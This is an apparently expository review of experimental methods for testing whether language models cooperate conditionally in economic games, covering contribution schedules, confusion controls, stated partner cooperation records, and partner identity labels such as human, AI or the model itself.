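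The same records could support a better test, which is to check whether each copy's contributions rose and fell with what it saw the others contribute in recent rounds. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of analysis for a repeated prisoner's dilemma that people had already played on large networks. The researchers calculated how often agents cooperated given the share of their neighbours that had cooperated in the previous round, separately for agents that had just cooperated and agents that had just defected.

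The researchers tested nine open-weight models and analysed Llama 4 in most depth because its average cooperation was closest to people's. Cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it did in the human groups. Selecting the model for its similarity to people may explain some of this agreement, and the agreement did not extend to how agents responded to their neighbours. The models' cooperation usually depended on their neighbours, but often more steeply than people's did. On a regular grid, the response after a defection sloped in the opposite direction to people's.

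Cooperation rates also varied less among the model agents than among people. On the grid, the standard deviation of individual rates was 0.07 for the models and 0.17 for people. In a version that reshuffled neighbours every round, simulated agents that all cooperated at random with the same probability, set to the human average, came closer to the human spread than the models did.

A response curve estimated from play still differs from a schedule, because a player may cooperate to influence later rounds and the neighbours' choices partly depend on what the player did earlier. The payoffs in this experiment make the curve even harder to interpret, because cooperating meant giving up 3 points against a cooperator and nothing against a defector. Unlike in a linear public goods game, a player therefore gave up more by cooperating when more neighbours cooperated.

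Classifying people by their play also leaves more of them without a type than classifying them by their schedules. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) classified people in 134 Honduran villages by how they responded to others' earlier contributions in a repeated public goods game. It found that 48.4% were conditional cooperators, 8.5% were free riders, and 40% fitted no type. The villagers differ from the students in most laboratory studies, so the method may not explain all of the difference from schedule-based results. Even so, shares based on a model's play are better compared with figures like these than with shares based on schedules.

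### Does a positive slope show confusion?

People sort into the same types when their partners are computers, so a positive slope may reflect a misunderstanding of the game. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West also found that people who misunderstood the game cooperated more. They found that standard control questions don't guarantee understanding, so the perfect quiz scores in the 2001 experiment are weak evidence that its participants understood the game.

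In the experiment with 845 participants, published as *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022), the partner made little difference to contributions. Participants contributed 89% as much with computers as with people, even though the computers contributed at random and participants had to click a button to confirm that they understood they were in a group with the computer only.

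The form of the question also mattered. When the experimenters pre-filled every row with 0, 30% of participants were free riders with the computers, compared with only one participant in 64 when they pre-filled every row with 20.

Perhaps people treat computers socially out of habit. *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma* reports that people cooperated with a computer about as often as with a human, but defected 16% more against a roulette wheel. Burton-Chellew and his co-authors reply that if people misapply social habits to computers, they may also misapply them to strangers in a laboratory, so their choices would still not reveal a considered preference.

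In *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, Katuščák and Miklánek avoided this dispute by using only human groups. Each subject filled in four schedules, and each new version removed one possible reason to match the others:

- In the standard version, the groupmates had chosen their own contributions.
- People outside the group then supplied the contributions, so matching could no longer return a groupmate's kindness.
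- Next, a computer drew the contributions at random, so there was nobody's example to follow, although a subject could still want equal payoffs.
- Finally, subjects responded to the average of three random numbers that had nothing to do with anyone's contribution.

Subjects' contributions still rose with the irrelevant numbers. By comparing slopes across versions, Katuščák and Miklánek attributed about two thirds of the conditional cooperation to residual factors such as confusion and anchoring (letting an irrelevant number influence an answer). A dislike of unequal payoffs accounted for about a quarter, conformity for a tenth and reciprocity for almost nothing. When different people completed the first and last versions, the residual share was 59% overall and 45% among subjects who showed a strong understanding of the instructions.

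Others think confusion matters less. Wang, Li and colleagues (*Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, 2024) gave subjects more training and found that they contributed more with people than with computers, and that the mix of types also differed. But Fosgaard and Wengström (*Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, 2024) point out that the experiment had no group with the usual amount of training, so it can't show that the extra training made the difference. *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* reports that telling people which strategies maximise their own and the group's income had no significant effect on their contribution schedules.

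Fallucchi and colleagues gave the most direct reply by changing the payoffs so that blind matching would sometimes hurt everyone. In one of their games, each token in the project still paid 40p to every member, but the tokens a player kept were worth different amounts, from 1p to £1.15. Seven of the 20 tokens were worth less than 40p, so a purely selfish player should contribute exactly 7, whatever the others do. Giving fewer leaves everyone worse off. If the others average 2 tokens and the player copies them, the player loses 75p compared with giving 7, and each of the others loses £2.

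This game separates players who look alike in the linear game:

| Others' average | Blind matching | Matching only where it helps the group | Maximising own earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 7 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 7 |

Of the 148 participants, 27% were strong conditional cooperators, who matched the others closely in the linear game. In the new games, most of them gave the amount that maximized their own earnings when the others gave little, and matched the others only when doing so raised the group's total earnings. People who misread the payoffs or copied numbers out of habit would not behave this way. Fallucchi and colleagues conclude that most strong conditional cooperators understand the game and are following a social norm of cooperation.

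But the reply applies to only some conditional cooperators. Another 22% of participants were weak conditional cooperators, and their behaviour was much more scattered in the new games. In two of the three games, it did not differ significantly from that of people who maximised their own earnings. Since human conditional cooperators usually give less than the other players do, many of them are closer to this group than to the strong matchers.

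### The same tests for a model

A researcher can run all of these checks on a model, with each version in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers don't carry over. In the version without partners, the researcher should say in the prompt that the numbers come from dice and affect nobody's earnings. Saying that they come from "a computer" is worse, because a model may take that to mean another AI system.

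The important measure is the difference between the slopes. If a model's slope is 0.6 when people chose the contributions and 0.5 when dice did, at most 0.1 of it is a response to other people. Teo's slope of 0.57 for the largest Qwen model was measured without a dice control, so some or all of it could be anchoring.

Comprehension questions are easy to add. Strømland and colleagues quote two that detect different mistakes. The first asks whether the earnings-maximising contribution depends on what the others give. The correct answer is "no", and most subjects in one experiment got it wrong. The second asks how much a player should give to earn the most when the others have given 30 in total, and the correct answer is "nothing".

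The questions should go in a separate conversation, because they could push the model towards maximising its earnings when it fills in the schedule. A correct answer is necessary but not sufficient, because a model can work out the best action and then not take it. GPT-4o, for example, found the dominant move and then chose at random.

The games with changed payoffs are probably the most useful test for recent models, because they also check the free-rider label. In the linear game, a selfish player gives 0, but a model may also give 0 because it saw that textbook solution in training. In the game above, a selfish player gives 7 tokens in every row, so a model that still gives 0 is not maximising its own earnings and may be repeating a memorised answer. The harmony game, in which cooperating always earns the most, is a two-action version of the same test.

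## Stating the partner's past cooperation

A contribution schedule covers every case at once, but they are all hypothetical. An experimenter can instead describe one partner, state how often it has cooperated, and ask the model for a single choice.

### What the record should contain

The most informative record of a partner's past cooperation is a number, such as "cooperated in 80% of past games". The experimenter can vary it in even steps and plot the model's cooperation against it. A label such as "cooperative" has no scale, so switching to another label might shift the model's expectations by 20 percentage points or by 80. Labels also carry praise or blame. A model might treat a "competitive" partner badly because the word sounds like a criticism, even if it expects the same move from that partner as from anyone else.

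A percentage alone doesn't show how many games it covers. Suppose a reader initially treats every cooperation rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After learning that a partner cooperated in 4 of 5 games, the reader should put the chance of cooperation in the next game at about 71%. After 80 of 100 games, the chance is about 79%. For partners that cooperated 20% of the time, the figures are 29% and 21%. The gap in expectations between the 80% and 20% partners is therefore 43 points after 5 games and 59 points after 100. A model that responds weakly to a five-game record may just be reasonably cautious about so little evidence.

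The partner's past opponents also matter. A partner that cooperated in only 20% of its games may have faced mostly defectors and retaliated. One that cooperated in 80% may cooperate only with players who have good records, and the model may have no record. The experimenter can rule out these interpretations by stating that all the past games were one-shot games against strangers.

Finally, the prompt should specify who will learn of the model's choice. The partner can usually infer the choice from its own payoff, which isn't a problem if the two never interact again. But if future partners will see the choice, even a model that only maximizes its own payoff may cooperate to protect its reputation.

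### How a good record changes the gain from defecting

A good record makes the partner seem more likely to cooperate, but depending on the payoffs, it can also change how much the model gains by defecting. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn 5 points each and two defectors earn 3 each. If only one player cooperates, that player earns 2 points and the defector earns 7.

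Suppose a model plays this game once and believes that its partner will cooperate with probability p. Its expected points are:

cooperating: 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p

defecting: 7p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 4p

gain from defecting: 1 + p

Defecting gains 1 point against a partner that is certain to defect and 2 points against one that is certain to cooperate. A player that cares only about points therefore has more reason to defect against a more cooperative partner. It would always defect if it made no mistakes. If it sometimes cooperates by mistake, and does so less often when more points are at stake, it will cooperate slightly less with cooperative partners than with uncooperative ones.

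Steady altruism doesn't produce more cooperation with good partners either. By cooperating, the model raises its partner's payoff by 3 points if the partner cooperates (from 2 to 5) and by 4 if the partner defects (from 3 to 7). If the partner cooperates with probability p, the average gain is 4 − p, while the model itself loses 1 + p on average. A player who values the partner's points half as much as its own cooperates when half of 4 − p exceeds 1 + p. This is true only when p is below two thirds, so such a player would cooperate with bad partners and defect against good ones.

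A dislike of unequal payoffs has the opposite effect. Suppose a player feels each point of difference between the two payoffs as a loss of 0.6 points, whichever player is ahead. When only one player cooperates, the payoffs differ by 5 points, so this player feels a loss of 3 points. Exploiting a cooperator is then worth 4 instead of 7, and being exploited is worth −1 instead of 2. With these values, cooperating is the better choice only when p is above 80%.

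| Partner's chance of cooperating | Gain from defecting | Cares only about own points | Values partner's points at half its own | Dislikes unequal payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| 50% | 1.5 | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| 90% | 1.9 | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |

So if a model in a one-shot game with these payoffs cooperates more with partners described as more cooperative, neither self-interest nor a fixed concern for others explains it. The remaining explanations are a conditional motive, such as fairness or reciprocity, a misunderstanding, or a reaction to the wording. The stated cooperation rates should go up to 100%, because a player with the dislike of inequality in the example would look like a free rider in an experiment that stopped at 70%.

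Other payoffs make the test easier or harder to pass. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues used, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, defecting gains exactly 1 point at every value of p, so the partner's record doesn't change how much a player gives up by cooperating. With payoffs of 5, 4, 3 and 0, the gain from defecting is 3 − 2p, which falls from 3 points against a certain defector to 1 point against a certain cooperator. A mildly generous player might then cooperate more with more cooperative partners simply because it gives up fewer points.

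People do respond to changes of this sort. In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (Baader, Gächter and colleagues, 2022), people played eight sequential prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. Few second movers were conditional cooperators in all eight, and most changed strategy between games. So if a model playing under the 7, 5, 3, 2 payoffs cooperates equally often whatever the partner's record, the record may have no effect, or a tendency to match a cooperative partner may be cancelling out the stronger incentive to exploit it. Payoffs that keep the gain from defecting constant avoid this ambiguity, so they are better for measuring how strongly a model responds to the record.

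### Why repetition blurs the test

The calculation changes when the players meet repeatedly. Suppose the game has the same payoffs but lasts 20 rounds, and the partner copies the model's previous move. Defecting in the first round earns the model 7 points instead of 5. If both players then defect in the remaining 19 rounds, the model earns 2 points a round less than under mutual cooperation, or 38 less over those rounds. Even if it returns to cooperation at once, it earns 2 points instead of 5 in the second round and ends up 1 point behind. Against a partner that always defects, each cooperative move earns the model 1 point less than defecting and gains it nothing in later rounds.

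A purely selfish player may cooperate with a partner that has a good record, to protect a profitable relationship, and defect against one with a bad record. A conditional cooperator would do the same. The selfish player has this reason to cooperate only if it thinks the partner reacts to its moves, because it earns the most against an unconditional cooperator by defecting in every round. A cooperation rate alone doesn't show whether a partner reacts to the player's moves or cooperates unconditionally.

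### Reputation, play and facial expressions over 20 rounds

De Melo and colleagues ran a repeated game of this kind, so their results carry this ambiguity. They tested three older models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) and three newer reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2). The prompt presented the game as a choice between investing in a green project and a blue one, so that neither option had a name that sounded like the right answer. It described the partner as a participant from an online pool, but a script made the partner's choices. The experiment varied three things independently:

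- The partner's reputation was "cooperative", "competitive" or unknown. The prompt said that it came from a questionnaire, so it was a label for the partner's general outlook and not a record of past moves.
- The partner followed either a generous strategy, which always rewarded cooperation and often let a defection pass, or an extortionate one, which cooperated just enough to keep the other player cooperating while it took the larger share.
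- After each round the model saw a picture of the partner's face. Some partners looked happy after mutual cooperation and regretful after exploiting the model, others showed the reverse, and others stayed neutral.

This gave 18 combinations. Each older model played 39 games in every combination and each reasoning model played 10.

The reasoning models cooperated in 61.9% of rounds when the partner had a good reputation and 41.5% when it had a bad one. The partner's actual play mattered far more. The models cooperated in 91.2% of rounds with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionate ones. The facial expressions had no overall effect on these models, although they affected the older ones.

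The comparison between reputation and play is uneven because a questionnaire label is weak evidence of what someone will do in this game, while 20 rounds of play are strong and direct evidence. Any sensible player would give more weight to the play. A fairer comparison would tell the player the partner's cooperation rate in a hundred earlier games with the same payoffs.

The 20-point gap is an average over 20 rounds, so it also combines the model's response to the label with the effects of later play. The scripted partners reacted to the model's moves. If the bad label led a model to defect in the first round, the partner became more likely to defect in the next, which gave the model a further reason to defect. Later play could also weaken the label's effect.

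De Melo and colleagues fitted strategies to the models' play. When the partner's reputation was good or unknown, the best-fitting strategies were the same in 17 of 18 cases: copying the partner's last move against extortion, and always cooperating against generosity. Only a bad reputation made a clear difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, opened with a defection against generous partners that had a bad reputation but soon switched to cooperation. So these models seem to have treated a stranger about as well as a partner described as cooperative, and the label mostly served as a warning, which they disregarded once the partner behaved well, though GPT-5.2 was slower to do so.

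The older models were less consistent. For GPT-4o, reputation mattered almost as much as the partner's strategy. De Melo and colleagues measured this with partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor explains once the other factors are set aside. It was 0.66 for reputation and 0.72 for strategy. For people who had played the same game in an earlier experiment, it was 0.016 for reputation and 0.183 for strategy. Part of the gap between GPT-4o and people arises because a model's repeated runs vary much less than different people do, so an effect of the same size explains a larger share of the variation.

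Results from six open-weight models were even more mixed, with only five games per combination. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 rarely cooperated with partners that had a bad reputation, even when those partners played generously. Llama 4 and Kimi-VL responded little or inconsistently to reputation, and sometimes cooperated less with a partner described as cooperative than with an unknown one. A response in the expected direction is therefore common but not universal.

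Some of the models' explanations fit the strategic reading of these results. Gemini 3 once chose to cooperate with a partner that had a bad reputation, even though it expected that partner to retaliate for an earlier defection. One reason it gave was that "there are 19 rounds remaining", a motive that a one-shot game removes. The models' stated predictions also changed with the partner's reputation. Their choices in the last round, when no future rounds remained, differed sharply from model to model.

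### Records of actual moves

Tewolde and colleagues gave models real records of their partners' past play instead of labels. In one-shot games without these records, only the older GPT-4o cooperated often, about half the time in most games. The researchers then added a reputation system in which models met a new partner each round, with an 80% chance of another round. The prompt listed the partner's actions in the last three rounds and how many points it had earned.

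In the prisoner's dilemma, the average payoff rose from 1.10 to 1.41 points. Each act of cooperation adds 1 point to the pair's total, so cooperation rose from about 10% to about 41%. Most of the original 10% came from GPT-4o. Across all four dilemmas in the study, the system moved the average outcome from 7% to 32% of the way between universal defection and full cooperation.

A second version of the system also showed whom the partner had played against and what those players had done before. The average outcome reached only 23% of the way to full cooperation, even though this information should in theory help a model tell an unprovoked defection from a justified punishment. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the extra information, or the way the prompt presented it, did more harm than good. An experimenter who wants to state whom the partner played against should probably use one sentence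 rather than a long log.

These figures don't isolate the effect of knowing the partner's record, because the reputation prompt also told the model that future partners would see its move and might act on it. Every model had instructions to maximise its own points, and building a good reputation can help it do that. An experimenter could separate the two effects by showing the model its partner's record while hiding the model's own move from future partners.

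The models' responses to partners' records only partly support the idea that they reward good partners. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history, which is the opposite of what a player who rewards good conduct should do. This comparison is flawed because partners lacked a history only in the first round, so it also compares early play with later play. In addition, a partner that cooperated in the previous round may have defected in the round before that.

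Tewolde and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons the models gave for their moves. It found no appeals to reciprocity under the reputation system, although some appeared when a model kept the same partner. Uncertainty about the other players came up in 58% of the explanations. The models were instructed to maximise points, so the lack of appeals to reciprocity isn't surprising and may not carry over to a neutral prompt.

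With the simpler records, the average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%. This seems to count against the idea that the models cooperated to protect their reputations, because a player doing so should cooperate more when more rounds are likely. But Tewolde and colleagues gave early rounds more weight when the chance of another round was low. If cooperation declines over time, this weighting alone could produce the drop. With the longer records, there was no steady trend.

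### Stated and experienced records

A model can also learn its partner's cooperation rate by playing. In an early example, *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100 rounds against a partner that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. The prompt included a log of the last ten rounds but not this probability.

All three models tended to cooperate more as the partner's cooperation rate rose, but the pattern differed between them. Llama 2 almost never cooperated with partners whose rate was 40% or less, and its cooperation rose most steeply between 60% and 70%. Llama 3 cooperated less than 30% of the time unless the partner always cooperated, and then it almost always cooperated. GPT-3.5 cooperated 20% to 40% of the time even with partners that usually defected, but it never cooperated all the time with any partner. These models are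 now far out of date, but the results still show why testing one good record and one bad one is not enough. An experiment that compared partner rates of 10% and 90% would have found a large effect in Llama 2 and very little in Llama 3, although Llama 3 responded strongly to a perfect record.

A cooperation rate that a model experiences in play differs from one it is told. The experienced rate is noisier, since a partner with a true rate of 70% will often cooperate from five to nine times in ten rounds. It also reflects how the partner has treated the model, so the model may defect out of resentment or to punish the partner, motives that a record of games with strangers shouldn't provoke. And as in any repeated game, the model may cooperate to influence what the partner does later. The random partners didn't react to anything, so cooperating with them could only lose points, but the models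 had no way to be sure of that.

The effect of experience also depends on how well the model reads a log. Against a partner that always defected, Llama 2 soon settled into defection when it could see only the last ten rounds. When Fontana and colleagues showed it the whole history, it drifted back and was cooperating fully after about 50 rounds. They suggest that Llama 2 generally preferred the positive-sounding option and couldn't extract from a long prompt the fact that its partner always defected. Its cooperation therefore doesn't show that it was willing to cooperate with a partner that never did. A stated cooperation rate of 0% would have put the partner's record in a single line.

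An experimenter can also write a history into the prompt that never took place. *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (Chojnacki, 2025) tested small open models this way in the fourth round of a prisoner's dilemma, using all 64 histories possible from three earlier rounds with four outcomes each. This made the history independent of the model's disposition, as an exogenous manipulation requires, whereas in real play a model's own moves help shape the history it later sees. The drawback is that the prompt attributes to the model moves it might never have made, so a surprising response may come from the model staying consistent with those moves.

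In a separate trial in which the rounds were actually played, Chojnacki found that the behavior of an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, varied widely between games under identical conditions. Against a partner that never defected, it defected more than 60% of the time in some games and almost never in others, even at a temperature of 0.1. Its behavior in a single game could easily be mistaken for a response to the partner, so each stated record also needs to be tested many times.

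None of these four experiments combines a numerical cooperation rate with a one-shot game. In a cleaner design, the prompt would describe a single game with no later rounds, state the partner's cooperation rate, between 0% and 100%, over a fixed number of past games with strangers, and avoid telling the model to maximise its points. Some runs should omit the record, to show whether a good record raises cooperation or a bad one lowers it. Recent models cooperate so rarely in one-shot games that a bad record may not be able to lower cooperation further.

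### Raising people's expectations

*Who Cooperates?* (2017) reports a similar experiment on people, run as part of representative surveys of 8,500 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents played a public goods game, and the experimenters varied how much cooperation different groups expected from others. Those who expected more cooperation contributed significantly more.

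The result is in the same direction as Frey and Meier's weaker one on student donations. The samples represent whole populations, so this result doesn't depend on the habits of students.

The survey also collected contribution schedules. Almost half of the population were conditional cooperators, close to the share that Fischbacher and colleagues found among their 44 subjects. The conditional cooperators were richer, younger and more educated on average than other respondents. Students tend to be young and educated, so student samples may contain too many conditional cooperators to serve as a baseline for people in general.

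A researcher could combine the two methods in the same way for a model and check whether their results agree. Suppose a model's schedule has a slope of 0.6, and a better record raises its prediction of the others' average contribution from 4 tokens to 14. If the model applies its schedule to its own prediction, it should contribute about 6 tokens more. If its contribution rises by only 1 token, either the schedule doesn't describe how the model behaves when it faces a particular group, or the model doesn't act on the prediction it stated.

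## Telling the model its partner is a human, another model or itself

A model that is told its partner's cooperation rate can roughly predict what the partner will do next. Telling it only that the partner is a human, another model or itself gives it no such figure, and the experimenter can't see what the model infers from the identity.

### Two things an identity can change

Stating a partner's record is meant to change the model's belief b without changing its attitude a. Stating the partner's identity can change either. A model might expect humans to cooperate more than AI systems do, and it might also care more about a human's payoff than about an AI's.

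A model that contributes 6 tokens with a human partner and 3 with an AI may be a conditional cooperator that expects less from AIs, or it may treat the two differently even when it expects the same from them. In the first case, it could give 0.6 tokens for each token it expects from any partner, and expect 10 from the human but only 5 from the AI. In the second, it could expect 10 from both, but give 0.6 tokens per expected token to humans and 0.3 to AIs.

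There are two fairly easy ways to separate these cases. The experimenter can ask for a contribution schedule under each identity. The first model's two schedules would be identical, and the second model's schedule for AIs would be half as steep. The experimenter can also give both partners the same record, describing either a human or an AI that cooperated in 80 of 100 past games. If the model still treats them differently, expectations are probably not the whole reason, although the model might trust the record more for one kind of partner than for the other.

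What a model is told about its partner's identity changes what it expects. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) had 28 models play a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others guess at random, the average is 50 and the best guess is 33. If the others have worked that out, the best guess is 22, and so on down to 0 for players who all reason perfectly and expect the same of each other. Players can't help a partner in this game, so a different guess should mostly reflect a different expectation.

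The prompts were identical except for the words "humans", "other AI models" or "AI models like you". Of the 28 models, 21 guessed significantly lower against AIs than against humans. The median guess among these 21 was 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI. Kim selected these 21 because they showed this difference, so the 20-point gap does not describe all the models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, typically guessed 50 against everyone.

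Kim interprets the result as self-awareness, but a belief that AIs play as game theory prescribes would be enough to produce it. A model with that belief should also expect an AI to defect in a one-shot dilemma. A conditional cooperator would then defect against AI partners even if it cared about them as much as about people.

A label can also change behaviour when it contains no information about the partner. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, asked 12 open-weight models questions with known answers, after showing them seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. Without labels, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. The rate was 16.4% when the prompt put the model and its peers in "Group Blue", and 4.2% when it put the peers in "Group Green" instead.

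This test measured conformity rather than cooperation, and the effects were much smaller when the models reasoned before answering (8.0% and 4.8%, against 6.7% without labels). Still, it suggests that an arbitrary label would be a useful control in identity experiments. If "a player from Group Green" lowers cooperation as much as "an AI model" does, the model may just be reacting to its partner being an outsider.

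### Writing comparable descriptions

The descriptions should differ only in the words that identify the partner. For example:

- "The other player is a human participant."
- "The other player is an AI participant."
- "The other player is a [model's own name] participant."

When the partner description changes, the rules, the payoffs, the instructions and the number of times the prompt mentions the partner should stay the same, but it is easy to get this slightly wrong. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) asked models to divide money with either "a person" or "another artificial intelligence model". The two prompts are otherwise almost the same, but the word "another" also reminds the model that it is an AI, a reminder missing from the "person" version.

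A condition without any label is useful, but it may not be neutral. When Soffer and colleagues labelled peers who gave wrong answers as AI assistants, conformity rose from 13.3% without a label to 17.4%. Labelling them as humans gave 11.8%, not significantly different from no label. One explanation they suggest is that the models already assumed that unlabelled participants were human. Directly comparing "human" with "AI" labels avoids this problem.

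In a repeated game, the partner's actual behaviour also has to be the same under every label. Jiang, Yang and colleagues did this with human subjects in *When Trust Collides* (2025). Thirty people each played three 50-round prisoner's dilemmas. They were told that their partners were a human, a rule-based program and a language model, but GPT-4 Turbo played all three. The declared identity significantly affected most of the measures of cooperation. This control is incomplete, because GPT-4 Turbo could respond to the subjects' moves, as de Melo and colleagues' scripted partners did, and so amplify a label's initial effect.

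### Human or AI partners

Araujo and Uhlig tested six models in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the other player rejects it, neither gets anything. The sums ranged from $10 to $10,000, with 50 runs for each combination of conditions. In some runs the model advised a user, but only the runs in which it played for itself are relevant here. The table gives the effect of replacing an AI partner with a person, in percentage points of the sum.

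| Model | Change in the share it offers | Change in the smallest share it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | +20.0 | +6.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −7.5 | −9.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | +10.7 | +0.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +32.5 | +43.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −21.7 | −25.0 |
| Mistral 7B | +15.0 | +0.3 (not significant) |

Four models offered more to a person and two offered less. A higher offer could be selfish rather than generous, because a selfish proposer should also offer more to someone who is more likely to reject a low offer. Many of the models' explanations describe rejection as the main risk. This is probably why GPT-5 mini offered people more. It was willing to accept almost nothing from either kind of partner, yet it offered people about 11 points more, as if it expected them to reject low offers that it would accept.

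The smallest share a responder will accept is more informative, because the responder can set it without predicting the partner's offer, so such a prediction can't explain any effect of the partner's identity. The two Llama models show large effects in opposite directions. The smaller one required about 14% of $10 from an AI but about 58% from a person, while the larger one required 25 percentage points less from a person than from an AI. The models may apply different standards of fairness to people and AIs, but the data don't show whether they do.

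The averages also hide a strong dependence on the amount of money. According to the regressions, DeepSeek offered a person half of the sum at every stake, but its offer to an AI fell from 54% of $10 to 6% of $10,000. Gemma offered a person 39 percentage points less than an AI at $10 and 24 points more at $10,000. An experiment that used only one of these stakes would have missed both reversals, so it makes little sense to speak of a single effect of a human partner on these models, most of which are small and already dated.

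A label may work partly through a stereotype. In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) used a trust game in which the experimenter triples the money sent. They asked GPT-4.1 what fraction a player would return, and varied the description of the sender, using descriptions such as "an AI", "a doctor" and several public figures. Its average prediction ranged from 29.8% to 44.7%.

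In a second test, describing the sender as warm raised the predicted return by 16.1 points, while describing the sender as competent but not warm raised it by only 1.7. A formula based on these two traits accounted for 81% of the variation across the original descriptions. The predictions concern how a player would treat the sender, not what the sender would do. They suggest that if a model sees humans as warmer than AIs, it may treat them better even when it expects the same behaviour from both.

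None of these games is a social dilemma. De Melo and colleagues told their models that the partner was a participant from an online pool, but had no matching condition with an AI partner, so their results don't show what effect the human label had.

### Naming the model itself

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, did use a social dilemma, though with AI partners only. Their main experiments were two-player public goods games of 20 rounds. Each player received 10 points a round, and the experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and split the result equally. Players therefore lost 0.2 points for each point they contributed, much less than the 0.6 per token that givers lost in the 2001 experiment with people.

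Long and Teplica had GPT-4o play against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick play against Qwen3 235B. In one condition, the prompt told each model that it was playing with "one other AI agent". In the other, the prompt falsely named the model itself as its partner. Long and Teplica also told each model to serve the common good or to maximise its own payoff, or gave it no goal beyond the rules. They ran all nine combinations of these instructions, with 100 games in each.

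They then repeated the experiment with reworded prompts that no longer reminded the models of the rules and the partner's name in every round, or asked for reasoning before each contribution. The table shows how much the average contribution changed, in points out of 10, when the prompt named the model itself as its partner, for the three combinations in which both players had the same instruction.

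| Model | Common good, original | Common good, reworded | Neutral, original | Neutral, reworded | Selfish, original | Selfish, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.4 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

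In the original version, naming the model lowered contributions by 0.4 to 2.8 points when both players were told to serve the common good, and raised them by 2.0 to 3.3 points when both were told to be selfish. With neutral instructions, it changed them very little. One passage of the paper states that contributions also fell in the selfish pairing, but this contradicts the paper's table and its later summary.

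The rise under selfish instructions may have nothing to do with the name. In the main text, Long and Teplica quote the selfish prompt with a named partner as including an instruction to maximise the model's own payoff, but the full prompt in their appendix lacks that instruction. If they ran the appendix version, they compared models told to be selfish with models that weren't, and we would expect the second group to contribute more. The reworded prompts include the instruction in both conditions, and with them the rise almost disappears for GPT-4o and Claude and becomes a small fall for the other two models. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because several other things also changed.

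A missing instruction can't explain the fall under the common-good prompt, because that prompt includes its instruction in both conditions. The reminders might explain it. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes commented on them, and in one game it referred to a seventh reminder and "increasing emphasis on the competitive framing". Such comments appeared only when the prompt named the model, but they were rare, and the word "reminder" appeared in 41 of 18,000 rounds.

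Another problem is that the two players' contributions affected each other. In all nine combinations of instructions, Llama's and Qwen's contributions changed in the same direction. With neutral instructions, Llama gave 2.5 points more under its own name when Qwen had the selfish prompt, but 1.9 points less when Qwen had the common-good prompt. Llama's own prompts were the same in both cases, so it must have been responding to what Qwen contributed. The 20-round averages therefore include reactions to the partner's play, as in de Melo and colleagues' games.

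Long and Teplica report first-round gaps of 2 to 3 points in the original version for every model except Llama 4, so the change of prompt affected contributions before the models had any history to react to. But even in the first round, a selfish player may contribute to encourage its partner to do the same, and a model might think this works better, or worse, on a copy of itself. Long and Teplica didn't ask the models for predictions, so the experiment can't show whether the name changed what the models expected.

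With the reworded prompts, 34 of the 36 differences were smaller than one point. The two exceptions were both for Claude Sonnet 4. With the common-good instruction, it gave 1.3 points less when GPT-4o had neutral instructions and 1.2 points less when GPT-4o had selfish ones. GPT-4o and Claude each gave less under their own name in seven of the nine combinations, so there may be a weak negative effect for these two models.

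The new wording introduced its own mismatch, though. The prompt without a name referred to a game "against another AI" and to "your opponent", while the named version described a game "with" the model. The friendlier wording would probably raise contributions in the named condition. If it did, the real effect of the name on GPT-4o and Claude was somewhat more negative than the measured effect.

In a third experiment, four copies of the same model played together, 50 times for each prompt, and only the prompts differed between the two conditions. With the common-good instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 now gave up to about 2.5 points *more* when the prompt named it, and Llama 4 gave up to 1.5 points more. Qwen3 gave more for the first five rounds. With the selfish instruction, Qwen3 again gave up to 2.5 points more, but Llama 4 started to defect earlier and gave less. GPT-4o showed no significant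 differences.

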